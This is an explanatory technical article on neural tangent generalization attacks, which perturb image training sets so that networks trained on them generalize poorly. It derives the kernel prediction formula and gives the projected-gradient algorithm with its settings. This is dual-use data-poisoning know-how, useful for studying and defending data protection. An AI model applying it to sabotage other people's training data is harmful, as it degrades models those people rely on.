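# Neural tangent generalization attacks: using kernel theory to make training data unusable for deep networks

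## What the attack is meant to do and why it is hard to compute

A neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) alters a collection of training images so that a neural network trained on them does badly on ordinary images. The changes are small and the labels stay correct, so people can still use the collection as before. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) introduced the method for data owners who do not want strangers to train on their data. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a concept from the theory of how very wide networks learn, which can be used to predict the outcome of training without running it.

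An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent. Each step is meant to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. The goal of training is generalization, meaning accuracy on images outside the training set, and NTGA is designed to ruin that accuracy.

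### The data owner and the trainer

A data owner releases altered images, and a trainer collects them and trains a network on them. Yuan and Wu give the examples of online healthcare and music services, whose private or copyrighted data might otherwise be used to train a surveillance model or a music generator. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) describes a milder case, in which an organisation agrees to share internal data for peer assessment or academic research but would prefer that the recipient not get a working model from it. Security researchers call whoever tampers with training data the attacker, so in this literature the attacker is usually the data owner, protecting its own property.

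The owner must alter the images before release and cannot revise copies already in circulation, while the trainer can then choose any network, training recipe and preprocessing. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) explain that when the attack succeeds, the trainer may see high accuracy on the training images, and the failure appears only when the network is given unaltered ones.

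### What kind of attack this is

An adversarial example is an input altered at test time to fool a trained network. Data poisoning instead alters the training set, which damages the weights the network learns. NTGA is a form of data poisoning, but like adversarial examples, it uses changes too small to notice.

Most poisoning attacks have a narrower goal than making the network useless. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned images carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and the trained network misclassifies any input that bears it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack meant to control the prediction on one chosen test image. Attacks like these work best when the network otherwise behaves normally, because a trainer who sees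 poor accuracy will not deploy the model. A generalization attack lowers accuracy on all new data. Security researchers also call it an availability attack or an indiscriminate attack, and they call the altered images unlearnable examples. If the trainer notices the poor accuracy and discards the images, the data owner is no worse off.

The data owner, as Feng and colleagues point out, controls all of the released data but can change it only slightly, whereas a typical poisoner can drastically change the small share of the training set it controls.

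NTGA is a clean-label attack, which changes the images but leaves the labels correct. Changing the labels too would make the attack easier, since the loss depends on both, but it would spoil the data for legitimate users. An expert reviewing the dataset would also see the wrong labels, as Chan-Hon-Tong (2018) notes in *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise*.

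The perturbation limit ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Yuan and Wu set ε to 8/255, so a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 changes by at most 8. They allowed 0.1 of the full scale on bulbul and jellyfish photographs from ImageNet, and 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A change of nearly a third of the way from black to white is hard to call imperceptible, so the MNIST results are weaker evidence than the others about protecting real pictures.

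The difficulty of the attack depends on what the owner knows about the trainer's network. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture (the kinds of layers and their arrangement) but not the weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Someone who publishes images on the web is a black-box attacker, and can't even query the target as some black-box attackers can, because the trainer's network does not exist yet when the images are released. The owner has to compute the perturbations against a surrogate, a model that takes the place of the unknown network, and hope that they transfer to the real one.

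Calling the data owner a black-box attacker understates what the owner knows. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the training data nor the classifier, but a data owner knows the released images exactly.

### The two-level problem

The owner's task is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. In slightly simplified notation, the owner chooses P, with every entry between −ε and ε, to maximise

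L( f(X_val; θ*), Y_val )

where θ* is the value of θ that minimises

L( f(X + P; θ), Y ).

Here X stands for the training images and Y for their labels. P contains one perturbation for each image, so the owner releases X + P. The network is f, its weights are θ, and the loss is L. X_val and Y_val are validation images and their labels, which the owner keeps unaltered to represent the new data the trainer's network will be used on. The trainer ends up with the weights θ*. Yuan and Wu's general version also has a term Q for changes to the labels, and a clean-label attack sets Q to zero.

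The trainer carries out the minimisation by training as usual on the released images, and the owner carries out the maximisation by choosing P, knowing that the trainer will do this.

P does not appear directly in the loss that the owner wants to raise. The validation images are clean, so the perturbations can do harm only by changing the weights at which training arrives. If the owner climbs by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving P in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, the direction is

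dL_val/dP = (dθ*/dP)ᵀ ∇θ L_val.

The factor on the right, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, is routine to compute. The other factor, dθ*/dP, is hard to compute. It measures how sensitive each trained weight is to each pixel in the released data.

To see where that sensitivity comes from, write θₛ for the weights after s steps of gradient descent with step size α, and L_train for the loss on the released images. One step of training is

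θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − α ∇θ L_train(θₛ, P)

and differentiating both sides with respect to P gives

dθₛ₊₁/dP = (I − αHₛ) dθₛ/dP − αMₛ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, Hₛ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and Mₛ holds the mixed second derivatives with respect to the weights and pixels. The random starting weights do not depend on P, so the sensitivity starts at zero and accumulates, with each step feeding into the next. Computing an exact gradient therefore requires going back through every training step. Each step requires second derivatives and that step's weights, which the owner must either keep in memory or reconstruct.

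All of that computation produces a single update of P. Once P changes, θ* is out of date and the network must be trained again. For CIFAR-10, P has roughly 150 million entries.

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) avoided the memory problem by running gradient descent in reverse from the final weights, recovering earlier weights as needed. Their method also uses a shortened training run. They used it to poison a convolutional network (the standard design for images) with more than 450,000 weights. In this very small test, with ten poisoned points and 1,000 training digits, the network's error rose only slightly. The same treatment raised the error of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%.

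### Why convex models escape, and why that did not help

The problem is much easier for models whose training loss is convex, because any point where the slope of the loss is zero is then a global minimum. Logistic regression is one such model. Support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with the widest possible margin, are another. Cinà and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with pioneering this kind of two-level attack in 2012, against SVMs.

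With a convex loss one can forget how training got to θ* and use only the fact that it arrived. At the minimum the slope is zero:

∇θ L_train(θ*, P) = 0.

This optimality condition has to go on holding when P changes a little, so its derivative with respect to P is zero as well. That gives H · dθ*/dP + M = 0, and hence

dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹M

with H and M evaluated once, at the end of training. The whole history has dropped out.

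The shortcut fails for deep networks because it requires too much computation and because its assumptions do not hold. H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so it would have about 200 billion entries for the 450,000-weight network above, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Some numerical methods avoid writing H out, but Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that they still require training to reach the minimum of the loss with good precision. People who train deep networks routinely stop before that. The loss of a deep network is also not convex, so a zero slope does not identify the solution that a particular training run will find.

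Perturbations crafted against convex models transferred poorly to neural networks in early experiments. When Muñoz-González and colleagues used digits poisoned against logistic regression to attack their convolutional network, the attack was "totally ineffective". Demontis and colleagues found neural networks quite robust to poison made with simple linear surrogates. They suggested that a network has enough capacity to fit the odd-looking poisoned points without changing how it classifies everything else, and they described efficient availability attacks on neural networks as an open problem.

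Yuan and Wu cite these two papers as evidence that attacks on convex models do not transfer to deep networks. This claim is somewhat stronger than the experiments support. In tests on spam and ransomware data, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisoned data generated using linear models noticeably hurt a small network with ten hidden neurons. Both groups also added a limited number of heavily altered points to otherwise clean data. Neither tried changing every image slightly, and the capacity explanation is much less persuasive in that case because the network has no clean data left to learn from.

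### Two earlier methods for deep networks

Yuan and Wu compared NTGA with two methods that attack deep networks using small, clean-label changes. Each method avoids the two-level problem through a trade-off.

In Chan-Hon-Tong's Return Favor Attack, the attacker first picks weights θ̂ that perform terribly on the data to be misclassified, then adjusts each training image so that a network with those weights gives a higher score to the image's correct label. In Yuan and Wu's restatement, θ̂ maximises the validation loss, and P then minimises L( f(X + P; θ̂), Y ) with θ̂ held fixed. The attack doesn't require the derivative of θ*, and it takes about as much computation as making adversarial examples. It is called "Return Favor" because the attacker changes the images to suit θ̂ and hopes that training on them will produce θ̂ in return.

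Nothing in the method ensures that training will end up near θ̂. Chan-Hon-Tong calls this assumption "far from trivial" and supports it mainly by experiment, with a proof only for a restricted two-class case. The experimental setup also favored the assumption. The trainer kept a network pretrained on ImageNet frozen and fitted only an SVM on top, which is a convex problem with a predictable solution. The bad weights came from fitting the same kind of SVM to the test set and reversing the result. In that setting, changes of about 1% per pixel cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 53% to 22%. A trainer who starts from random weights and trains every layer could fit the altered images in many ways, and has no particular reason to end up near θ̂.

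Feng and colleagues kept the dependence of the weights on the perturbations. Their method, DeepConfuse, trains a second network, the generator, instead of optimising P directly. The generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation, and its final layer keeps every value within ε. Its weights are updated against a classifier that trains on the perturbed images.

Updating the two networks in simple alternation did not converge, so Feng and colleagues separated the updates and ran 500 trials. In each trial, a classifier with fresh random weights trained on the perturbed images while the program recorded its weights and its batch of images at every step. The program then returned to each recorded step, took one provisional training step on the perturbed batch, measured the classifier's loss on the clean version of that batch, and changed the generator to raise that loss. A variant that uses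 fewer resources updates a copy of the generator during training and needs no record.

Each of these updates accounts for only the next training step. This lets DeepConfuse avoid differentiating through the whole run, but it is an approximation, since a perturbation may do most of its damage through effects that build up over many steps. The method also requires hundreds of training runs and a delicate balance between two networks. Feng and colleagues report that their separated updates are much more stable in practice, but Yuan and Wu still count convergence as a weakness of the method.

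Yuan and Wu also class both methods as white-box, saying that both assume a known architecture and known weights. This is reasonable for the Return Favor Attack but doubtful for DeepConfuse, which gives the classifier new random weights in every trial. Feng and colleagues also found that DeepConfuse's finished perturbations worked well against other architectures, and even against random forests and SVMs. But DeepConfuse trains against only one architecture, so it makes no explicit provision for an unknown network. Yuan and Wu claim the first clean-label, black-box generalization attack on deep networks, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong repeat the claim. The claim depends on requiring a black-box attack to provide explicitly for an unknown network, not just to transfer to other models.

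According to Yuan and Wu, a better method must make the inner problem tractable without requiring convexity. The owner could then work out how changing P would change a trained network's predictions without fixing the weights beforehand or replaying the training. The surrogate must also represent networks that the owner has never seen, with other weights and architectures. Yuan and Wu use the average prediction of an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks for both purposes. Kernel theory gives a formula for this average at any chosen moment of training.

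## How the neural tangent kernel predicts a network's training

The weights of a deep network follow a complicated path during training, but if the network is very wide, its outputs follow a much simpler one. Kernel theory works with the outputs directly. To keep the notation simple, we consider a network with one output, f(x; θ), whose target is +1 for images of one class and −1 for images of the other.

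### The kernel

Suppose training takes one small step on a single image x′ with label y′, using the squared error ½(f(x′) − y′)² as the loss. Gradient descent with step size η (written α earlier) changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇θ f(x′).

All images pass through the same weights, so this step also changes the output on any other image x. For a small step, the change is close to the inner product of Δθ with the gradient of f(x):

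Δf(x) ≈ −η (f(x′) − y′) k(x, x′)

where

k(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x) · ∇θ f(x′).

This inner product of two output gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Each gradient has one number per weight, which measures how strongly the output responds to that weight. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when the outputs on the two images depend on the same weights in the same way. If the output on x′ is 0.4 too low, η is 0.1 and the kernel value is 0.5, a step on x′ raises the output on x by about 0.02. If the kernel value is zero, training on x′ does not change the output on x. Yuan and Wu describe the kernel as a score for how similarly the network treats two images.

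### From the kernel to a prediction

Now let each step use all n training images, and write f_n for the outputs on them and Y for their labels. The matrix K_nn holds the kernel value for every pair of training images. For m validation images with outputs f_m, the matrix K_mn holds the kernel values between each validation image and each training image. If the steps are small enough to treat the training time t as continuous, adding up the effects of all the training images gives

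df_n/dt = −η K_nn (f_n − Y)

df_m/dt = −η K_mn (f_n − Y).

These equations are gradient descent rewritten in terms of the network's outputs, and they hold for any network. They are hard to solve because the gradients depend on the weights, so both matrices change during training.

Kernel theory holds the kernel fixed at its starting value. This amounts to replacing the network with its tangent at the starting weights θ₀,

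f(x; θ₀) + ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the weights but still not in the pixels. The squared error of such a model is convex, so the owner gets back the tractability that deep networks lack. There is also no need to wait for training to reach a minimum, because the whole path has a formula.

To find it, write r = f_n − Y for the errors on the training images. The labels don't change, so

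dr/dt = −η K_nn r

and with K_nn constant the solution is

r(t) = exp(−η K_nn t) r(0).

The matrix exponential extends e^(−at) from a single equation to a system of equations. K_nn multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number λ, and the error in that direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt). Training therefore fits the directions with large λ first.

A network with random starting weights is as likely to begin with a positive output as with a negative one. On average f_n(0) is zero and r(0) is −Y, so the mean prediction on the training images is

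f_n(t) = (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y.

For the validation images, put r(t) into the equation for df_m/dt and add up the changes from time 0 to t. The integral of exp(−η K_nn s) over that period is (1/η) K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_nn t)). The factor η cancels, which leaves

f_m(t) = K_mn K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket times Y is the part of the labels that the network has fitted by time t. Multiplying by K_nn⁻¹ corrects for similarity between training images, so that two near-duplicates do not count as two separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying by K_mn then gives the predictions for the validation images, based on how similar each one is to each training image.

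With ten classes, Y has ten columns and the same formula applies to each. When training runs in discrete steps, (I − η K_nn)ᵗ replaces the exponential. The inverse exists if every λ is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that every λ is positive for a wide range of networks when the inputs are scaled to unit length.

### Why the formula needs no weights

The right-hand side contains labels, kernel values, a step size and a time, but no weights. In a particular finite network, the starting weights would matter because they determine both the starting outputs and the kernel.

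The starting outputs drop out by averaging. For one particular network, the derivation above gives the same formula plus the extra terms

f_m(0) − K_mn K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) f_n(0).

These terms are linear in the starting outputs, so they average to zero over random initialisations. The remaining expression is the mean prediction of infinitely many networks with the same architecture but different random initialisations. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived this mean and a formula for how widely individual networks' predictions vary around it, but NTGA uses only the mean.

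The kernel loses its dependence on the starting weights because of width. It is a sum over a great many weights, and in a wide network the random contributions even out, much as the share of heads settles down over many coin tosses. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers of a fully connected network grow, the kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity σ (the function each neuron applies to its input) and the variance of the starting weights. They compute it layer by layer, starting from

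Θ₁(x, x′) = Σ₁(x, x′) = x · x′ / d + β²

and continuing with

Σₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(u) σ(v)] + β²

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) E[σ′(u) σ′(v)] + Σₗ₊₁(x, x′).

Here d is the number of pixel values in an image, β sets the influence of the constant terms in each layer, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The signals that the two images produce in layer l are represented by u and v, a random Gaussian pair with covariance Σₗ. In the last line, the final term comes from training the newest layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it. The kernel is the value of Θ after the last layer. A data owner can compute it from the pixels of the two images and a few settings, without building a network.

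Width also explains why the kernel can stay fixed. When a network has an enormous number of weights, each one needs to change only slightly for the outputs to match the labels. Such small changes barely alter the gradients, so the kernel barely changes either. Researchers call this lazy training.

### A two-image example

Take two training images with labels +1 and −1, a similarity of 1 with themselves and a similarity of 0.2 with each other:

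K_nn = [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 1]], Y = (+1, −1).

A validation image of class +1 has similarity 0.6 to the first training image and 0.3 to the second, so K_mn = (0.6, 0.3). These numbers are made up for illustration.

Multiplying K_nn by Y gives (0.8, −0.8), which is 0.8 times Y. The labels therefore lie along an eigenvector with λ = 0.8, and the matrix exponential reduces to an ordinary one:

(I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y = (1 − exp(−0.8ηt)) Y.

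Applying K_nn⁻¹ divides by 0.8, which turns (+1, −1) into (1.25, −1.25). Weighting by the similarities gives 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, so the prediction is

f_m(t) = 0.375 (1 − exp(−0.8ηt)).

At ηt = 1 this is about 0.21, which is positive, so the average network classifies the image correctly, but by a small margin. Its outputs on the training images have reached about +0.55 and −0.55. The validation prediction is positive only because the image resembles the +1 example more than the −1 example, and an attack can change these similarities.

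### How wide is wide enough

The formula is exact only for an infinitely wide network trained with a small learning rate and squared-error loss. Together, these conditions keep the kernel fixed, which the formula also requires.

Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that, throughout training, the gap between a finite network and its tangent shrinks as the network gets wider, at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. They require a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

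Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity. If such a network is wide enough, then with high probability its kernel stays close to its starting value and its training error shrinks exponentially. Zhu wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, because the kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights move little, the weights move little only if the error shrinks quickly, and the error shrinks quickly only if the kernel stays nearly constant. Zhu avoids the circularity by considering the first time the weights could leave a small region around their starting values and showing that no such time exists.

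This theorem requires impractically large widths. Zhu calculates that the guarantee needs about 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion neurons for 16 training points, and between 10 and 55 quadrillion for 32. The approximation may be good at much smaller widths, but a data owner can't determine from the theory alone whether it holds for a network of ordinary size.

Experiments are much more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formulas closely throughout training. Networks of width 2,048, trained to tell horses from planes on 256 CIFAR-10 images, also stayed close to their tangents. So did a wide residual network (a convolutional design in which signals can skip layers) trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. That last result supports NTGA less than it seems to, because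 it compares the network with its own tangent at its starting weights, while NTGA uses the infinite-width kernel, which predicted finite networks less accurately in the same experiments. The error also grew with the size of the training set, so a width that is large enough for 256 images may be too small for 50,000.

Yuan and Wu checked this more directly by comparing their surrogate GP-FNN, the mean prediction of infinitely wide fully connected networks, with FNN, a real fully connected network with layers of 512 neurons. The two accuracy curves nearly coincide over 10,000 training steps, on both clean images and images altered by NTGA. Yuan and Wu attribute the remaining gap to FNN's finite width. The agreement on altered images is more useful, because an attack needs the formula to stay accurate on data designed to mislead. Still, FNN was an easy case because it has the same kind of layers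 and nonlinearity as the networks that GP-FNN averages over, and it trains on squared error, as the theory requires.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) report a much worse match in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. On simulated data, their networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons had a typical error of 0.207, against 0.063 for prediction with the matching kernel, though I would not read too much into the size of that gap. Adding a second hidden layer cut the networks' error by about 7%, but it hardly changed the error of two of the three kernel versions they tested and increased the error of the third.

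The data came from a random process whose covariance was the kernel, so kernel prediction used the best possible kernel for that data. Each network's predictions also contained noise from its random initialization, which the mean prediction lacks.

That noise accounts for much of the difference between networks and their kernels in some architectures. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10. The kernels beat single fully connected networks, but averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap. A data owner using the mean formula therefore predicts what a typical network will do, and any single network may do somewhat better or worse.

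### Learning rates and losses in ordinary training

Practitioners deliberately break the other assumptions because this tends to improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, can break the match with the kernel even in wide networks. Yuan and Wu trained one of their targets, the residual network ResNet18, with a learning rate that started at 0.1, momentum, and randomly flipped and cropped images, none of which appear in the formula.

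ResNet18 also trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. A network's outputs can reach their targets under squared error, but cross-entropy with ordinary labels sets a target probability of exactly 1, which the network can approach only by making its outputs larger and larger. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the weights then move far from their initial values and the kernel diverges from its infinite-width limit, however wide the network is. Their theorem concerns training that goes on forever, so a wide network that stops after a fixed number of steps may still be close to the fixed kernel.

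In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) found two ways to keep a wide network's kernel nearly constant under cross-entropy. One is to add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the starting weights. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class at least a small target probability, so the outputs can settle at finite values. Practitioners do use label smoothing, but ordinary weight decay can't replace the penalty because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

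### Feature learning

With a fixed kernel, the similarity between any two images is set before training begins. In the two-image example, the similarities stay at 0.6 and 0.3, and training only changes how the labels are weighted. A real network can change the similarities as it trains. Its inner layers may come to respond to wheels or fur, so that the network treats two photographs of cats as more alike even if their pixels have little in common. This process, called feature learning, is the main thing the formula leaves out.

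Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how the kernel changes during training in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained a small residual network normally for a while, then froze its kernel and continued with the tangent model. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and within three or four passes through the data it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. When they froze the kernel after 15% to 45% of the usual training time, the tangent model matched full training.

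Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) extended these tests in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They tracked the kernel of a ResNet18 over 100 training passes through CIFAR-10, and it neared its final form within about 30. A classifier built on the starting kernel reached 34% accuracy on clean test images, while one built on the kernel after ordinary training reached 85%.

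The gap between 34% and 85% probably overstates what feature learning contributes. In 2020, Lee and colleagues got 83.7% on CIFAR-10 from an infinite-width convolutional kernel with pooling (averaging over positions in the image), helped by preprocessing and by combining many predictors. They also found that the tangent models of finite networks with pooling train extremely slowly, which could partly explain the starting kernel's poor result. Without pooling, their best neural tangent kernel reached 70.5%. Yuan and Wu also left pooling out of GP-CNN, NTGA's convolutional surrogate, to avoid the extra computation.

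Recent reviews treat the lack of feature learning as a basic limit of the theory. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the approach elegant but conceptually limited for this reason, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025), however, challenges the standard conclusion that the activations of hidden neurons in infinitely wide networks do not vary during lazy training.

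The fixed-kernel approximation fits better when a network has already learned its features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model, as prediction with a fixed kernel, provided a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. But this kernel comes from the trained weights, so a data owner cannot compute it from the architecture alone.

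The training method also affects which kernel the network ends up with. Loo and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to raise its loss. The kernel again settled quickly, but it differed from the one ordinary training produced. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training halfway through, the kernel began to change again, though much less than it had at the start.

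In their most worrying result for NTGA, adversarial test images made to fool a classifier built on the starting kernel did not fool fully trained networks at all. NTGA alters training images, which can influence the features a network learns, so its perturbations may not fail in the same way. But they too come from a kernel fixed before training, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will work on a network whose kernel changes this much.

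## From the formula to a perturbed dataset

The kernel formula gives the outcome of training as a function of the training images. NTGA uses it to replace the training run in the two-level problem, then changes the images to make the predicted outcome as bad as possible.

### A single maximisation

Yuan and Wu put the mean prediction f̄ in place of the trained network's output. The owner now chooses P, with every entry between −ε and ε, to maximise

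L( f̄(X_val; t), Y_val )

where

f̄(X_val; t) = K̂_mn K̂_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K̂_nn t)) Y.

The hats mean that the kernel matrices use the perturbed training images. If xᵢ is a training image, pᵢ its perturbation and vᵢ a validation image, the entries are

K̂_nn[i, j] = k(xᵢ + pᵢ, xⱼ + pⱼ)

K̂_mn[i, j] = k(vᵢ, xⱼ + pⱼ).

Without the inner minimisation, P affects the loss only by changing how similar the training images are to each other and to the clean validation images.

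The gradient follows from the chain rule, because the loss depends on the predictions, the predictions on the kernel values, and the kernel values on the pixels. Software can differentiate each of these functions automatically. The calculation takes no more time for a training run of 4,096 steps than for one of eight, because t is just a number in the formula.

The new problem is still not convex in P, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Although the formula assumes squared error during training, the owner can use a different loss for L.

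### The algorithm

Yuan and Wu solve the problem by projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with any P whose entries lie between −ε and ε.
2. Build K̂_nn and K̂_mn from the current perturbed images.
3. Compute G, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to P.
4. Replace P with P + γ sign(G), where γ is a small step size.
5. Move any entry that has passed −ε or ε back to that limit.
6. Return to step 2 until r rounds are complete.

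Yuan and Wu's own notation uses η both for this step size and for the network's learning rate, which are separate quantities.

Step 4 uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. This suits a limit that applies to each pixel separately, because when the changes are small, the loss rises most if every pixel moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises it.

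Step 5, the projection, may have no effect on CIFAR-10. If the attack starts from P = 0, ten steps of 0.003 add up to at most 0.030, just under the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). On MNIST and ImageNet, ten steps can exceed the limit.

### Poisoning the two-image example

In the earlier example, a validation image of class +1 had similarity 0.6 to the +1 training image and 0.3 to the −1 training image. The two training images had similarity 0.2 to each other. Suppose that perturbing the training images changes these values to

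K̂_mn = (0.4, 0.5), K̂_nn = [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1]].

The labels (+1, −1) still lie along an eigenvector of the training matrix, now with λ = 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 turns them into (1.111, −1.111), and weighting by the new similarities gives 0.4 × 1.111 − 0.5 × 1.111 = −0.111. The prediction becomes

f_m(t) = −0.111 (1 − exp(−0.9ηt)).

The prediction has the wrong sign at every training time after zero, and it moves further in the wrong direction as training continues. At ηt = 1 it is about −0.07, compared with +0.21 for the clean data. The validation loss, half the squared error, rises from 0.31 to 0.57.

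The fit to the training images improves. At ηt = 1, the outputs on these images reach about ±0.59, up from ±0.55, so the trainer gets no warning from the training loss.

To see which change does the damage, write a and b for the validation image's similarities to the +1 and −1 training images, and c for the similarity between the two training images. The prediction is then

f_m(t) = (a − b) (1 − exp(−(1 − c)ηt)) / (1 − c).

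The prediction's sign depends only on a − b, which has fallen from 0.3 to −0.1. Lowering c speeds up training, but by itself it would have left the prediction at about +0.20.

A real attack is harder because the same perturbations have to raise the average loss over thousands of validation images. A change that makes a training image less similar to one validation image may make it more similar to another.

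### How small pixel changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 numbers. If every one of them changes by ε, the perturbation has length

ε√d = (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

A mid-grey image, with every value at 0.5, has length 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, so the largest allowed perturbation is about 6% as long as the image. On MNIST, with 784 values and ε = 0.3, the largest perturbation has length 8.4 and the grey image has length 14, a ratio of 60%.

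A small perturbation can still have a large effect if all its pixel changes push the similarity between two images in the same direction. Suppose the similarity has slope sᵢ with respect to pixel value i. Changing every value by ε, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, changes the similarity by about ε times the sum of |sᵢ|. If all d slopes have the same size s, this is εds, or about 96s on CIFAR-10. With random signs, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change would be only ε√d s, or 1.74s. Choosing the signs therefore makes the effect about 55 times as large without making any pixel change more visible.

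The effects also add up across images. The validation prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the training images, so tiny shifts in several thousand similarities can change the prediction substantially.

### Settings and surrogates

Yuan and Wu used ten rounds on all three datasets, with these settings:

| Dataset | Training images before the split | Limit ε | Step size γ | Block size b |
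|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 0.003 | 4,000 |
| Two-class ImageNet | 2,600 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 1,000 or 2,220 |

Of the two ImageNet block sizes, 1,000 comes from the paper and 2,220 from its supplement. The validation set sizes also differ between the two. According to the paper, Yuan and Wu set aside 15% of each training set for validation, which comes to 9,000 images for MNIST, 7,500 for CIFAR-10 and 390 for ImageNet. The supplement gives 10,000, 10,000 and 190.

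The supplement's figures are probably the ones used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because they leave 50,000 and 40,000 images to perturb, and each of these divides into exactly ten blocks. The ImageNet settings are harder to reconcile, because a block of 2,220 would hold almost all the images that remain after either split. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the main results, but anyone repeating the experiments would have to choose between the two splits.

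The validation images also create a problem for a real data owner, because releasing them clean alongside the perturbed ones would give the trainer usable data. The owner has to withhold them or perturb them in a separate run that uses other images for validation.

The surrogate can be either of two kernels. GP-FNN represents networks with five infinitely wide, fully connected layers and the error function, an S-shaped curve, as their nonlinearity. GP-CNN represents networks with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers have infinitely many channels and apply 5 × 5 filters in steps of two pixels. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

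The owner also has to choose t in advance. Yuan and Wu tried values from 1 to infinity and found that the choice matters a great deal.

### Joint perturbations and blocks

NTGA computes the perturbations for different images together. The prediction contains K̂_nn⁻¹, and changing one entry of a matrix can change every entry of its inverse. The best change to one image therefore depends on the changes to all the others. In the Return Favor Attack, each perturbation depends only on its own image and a fixed set of bad weights. Yuan and Wu call NTGA's perturbations collaborative and argue that many slight changes can do more harm when chosen together than when chosen separately.

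The full calculation is too large for most datasets. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, K̂_nn has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 10 gigabytes, and the computation must also hold other matrices of the same size, including the eigenvectors and the gradient.

Running time is a bigger obstacle. Yuan and Wu give it as O(n³), so doubling the number of images makes it about eight times as long. They evaluate the formula with Neural Tangents, a software library for infinitely wide networks. For a finite t, the library's *neural_tangents.predict.gradient_descent_mse* function finds all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the training matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. When t is infinite, the exponential vanishes and the function solves the remaining equations by Cholesky factorisation, which is faster but still cubic in n. Software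 usually stores the result and reuses it, but NTGA changes the matrix in every round, so it has to recompute the result each time.

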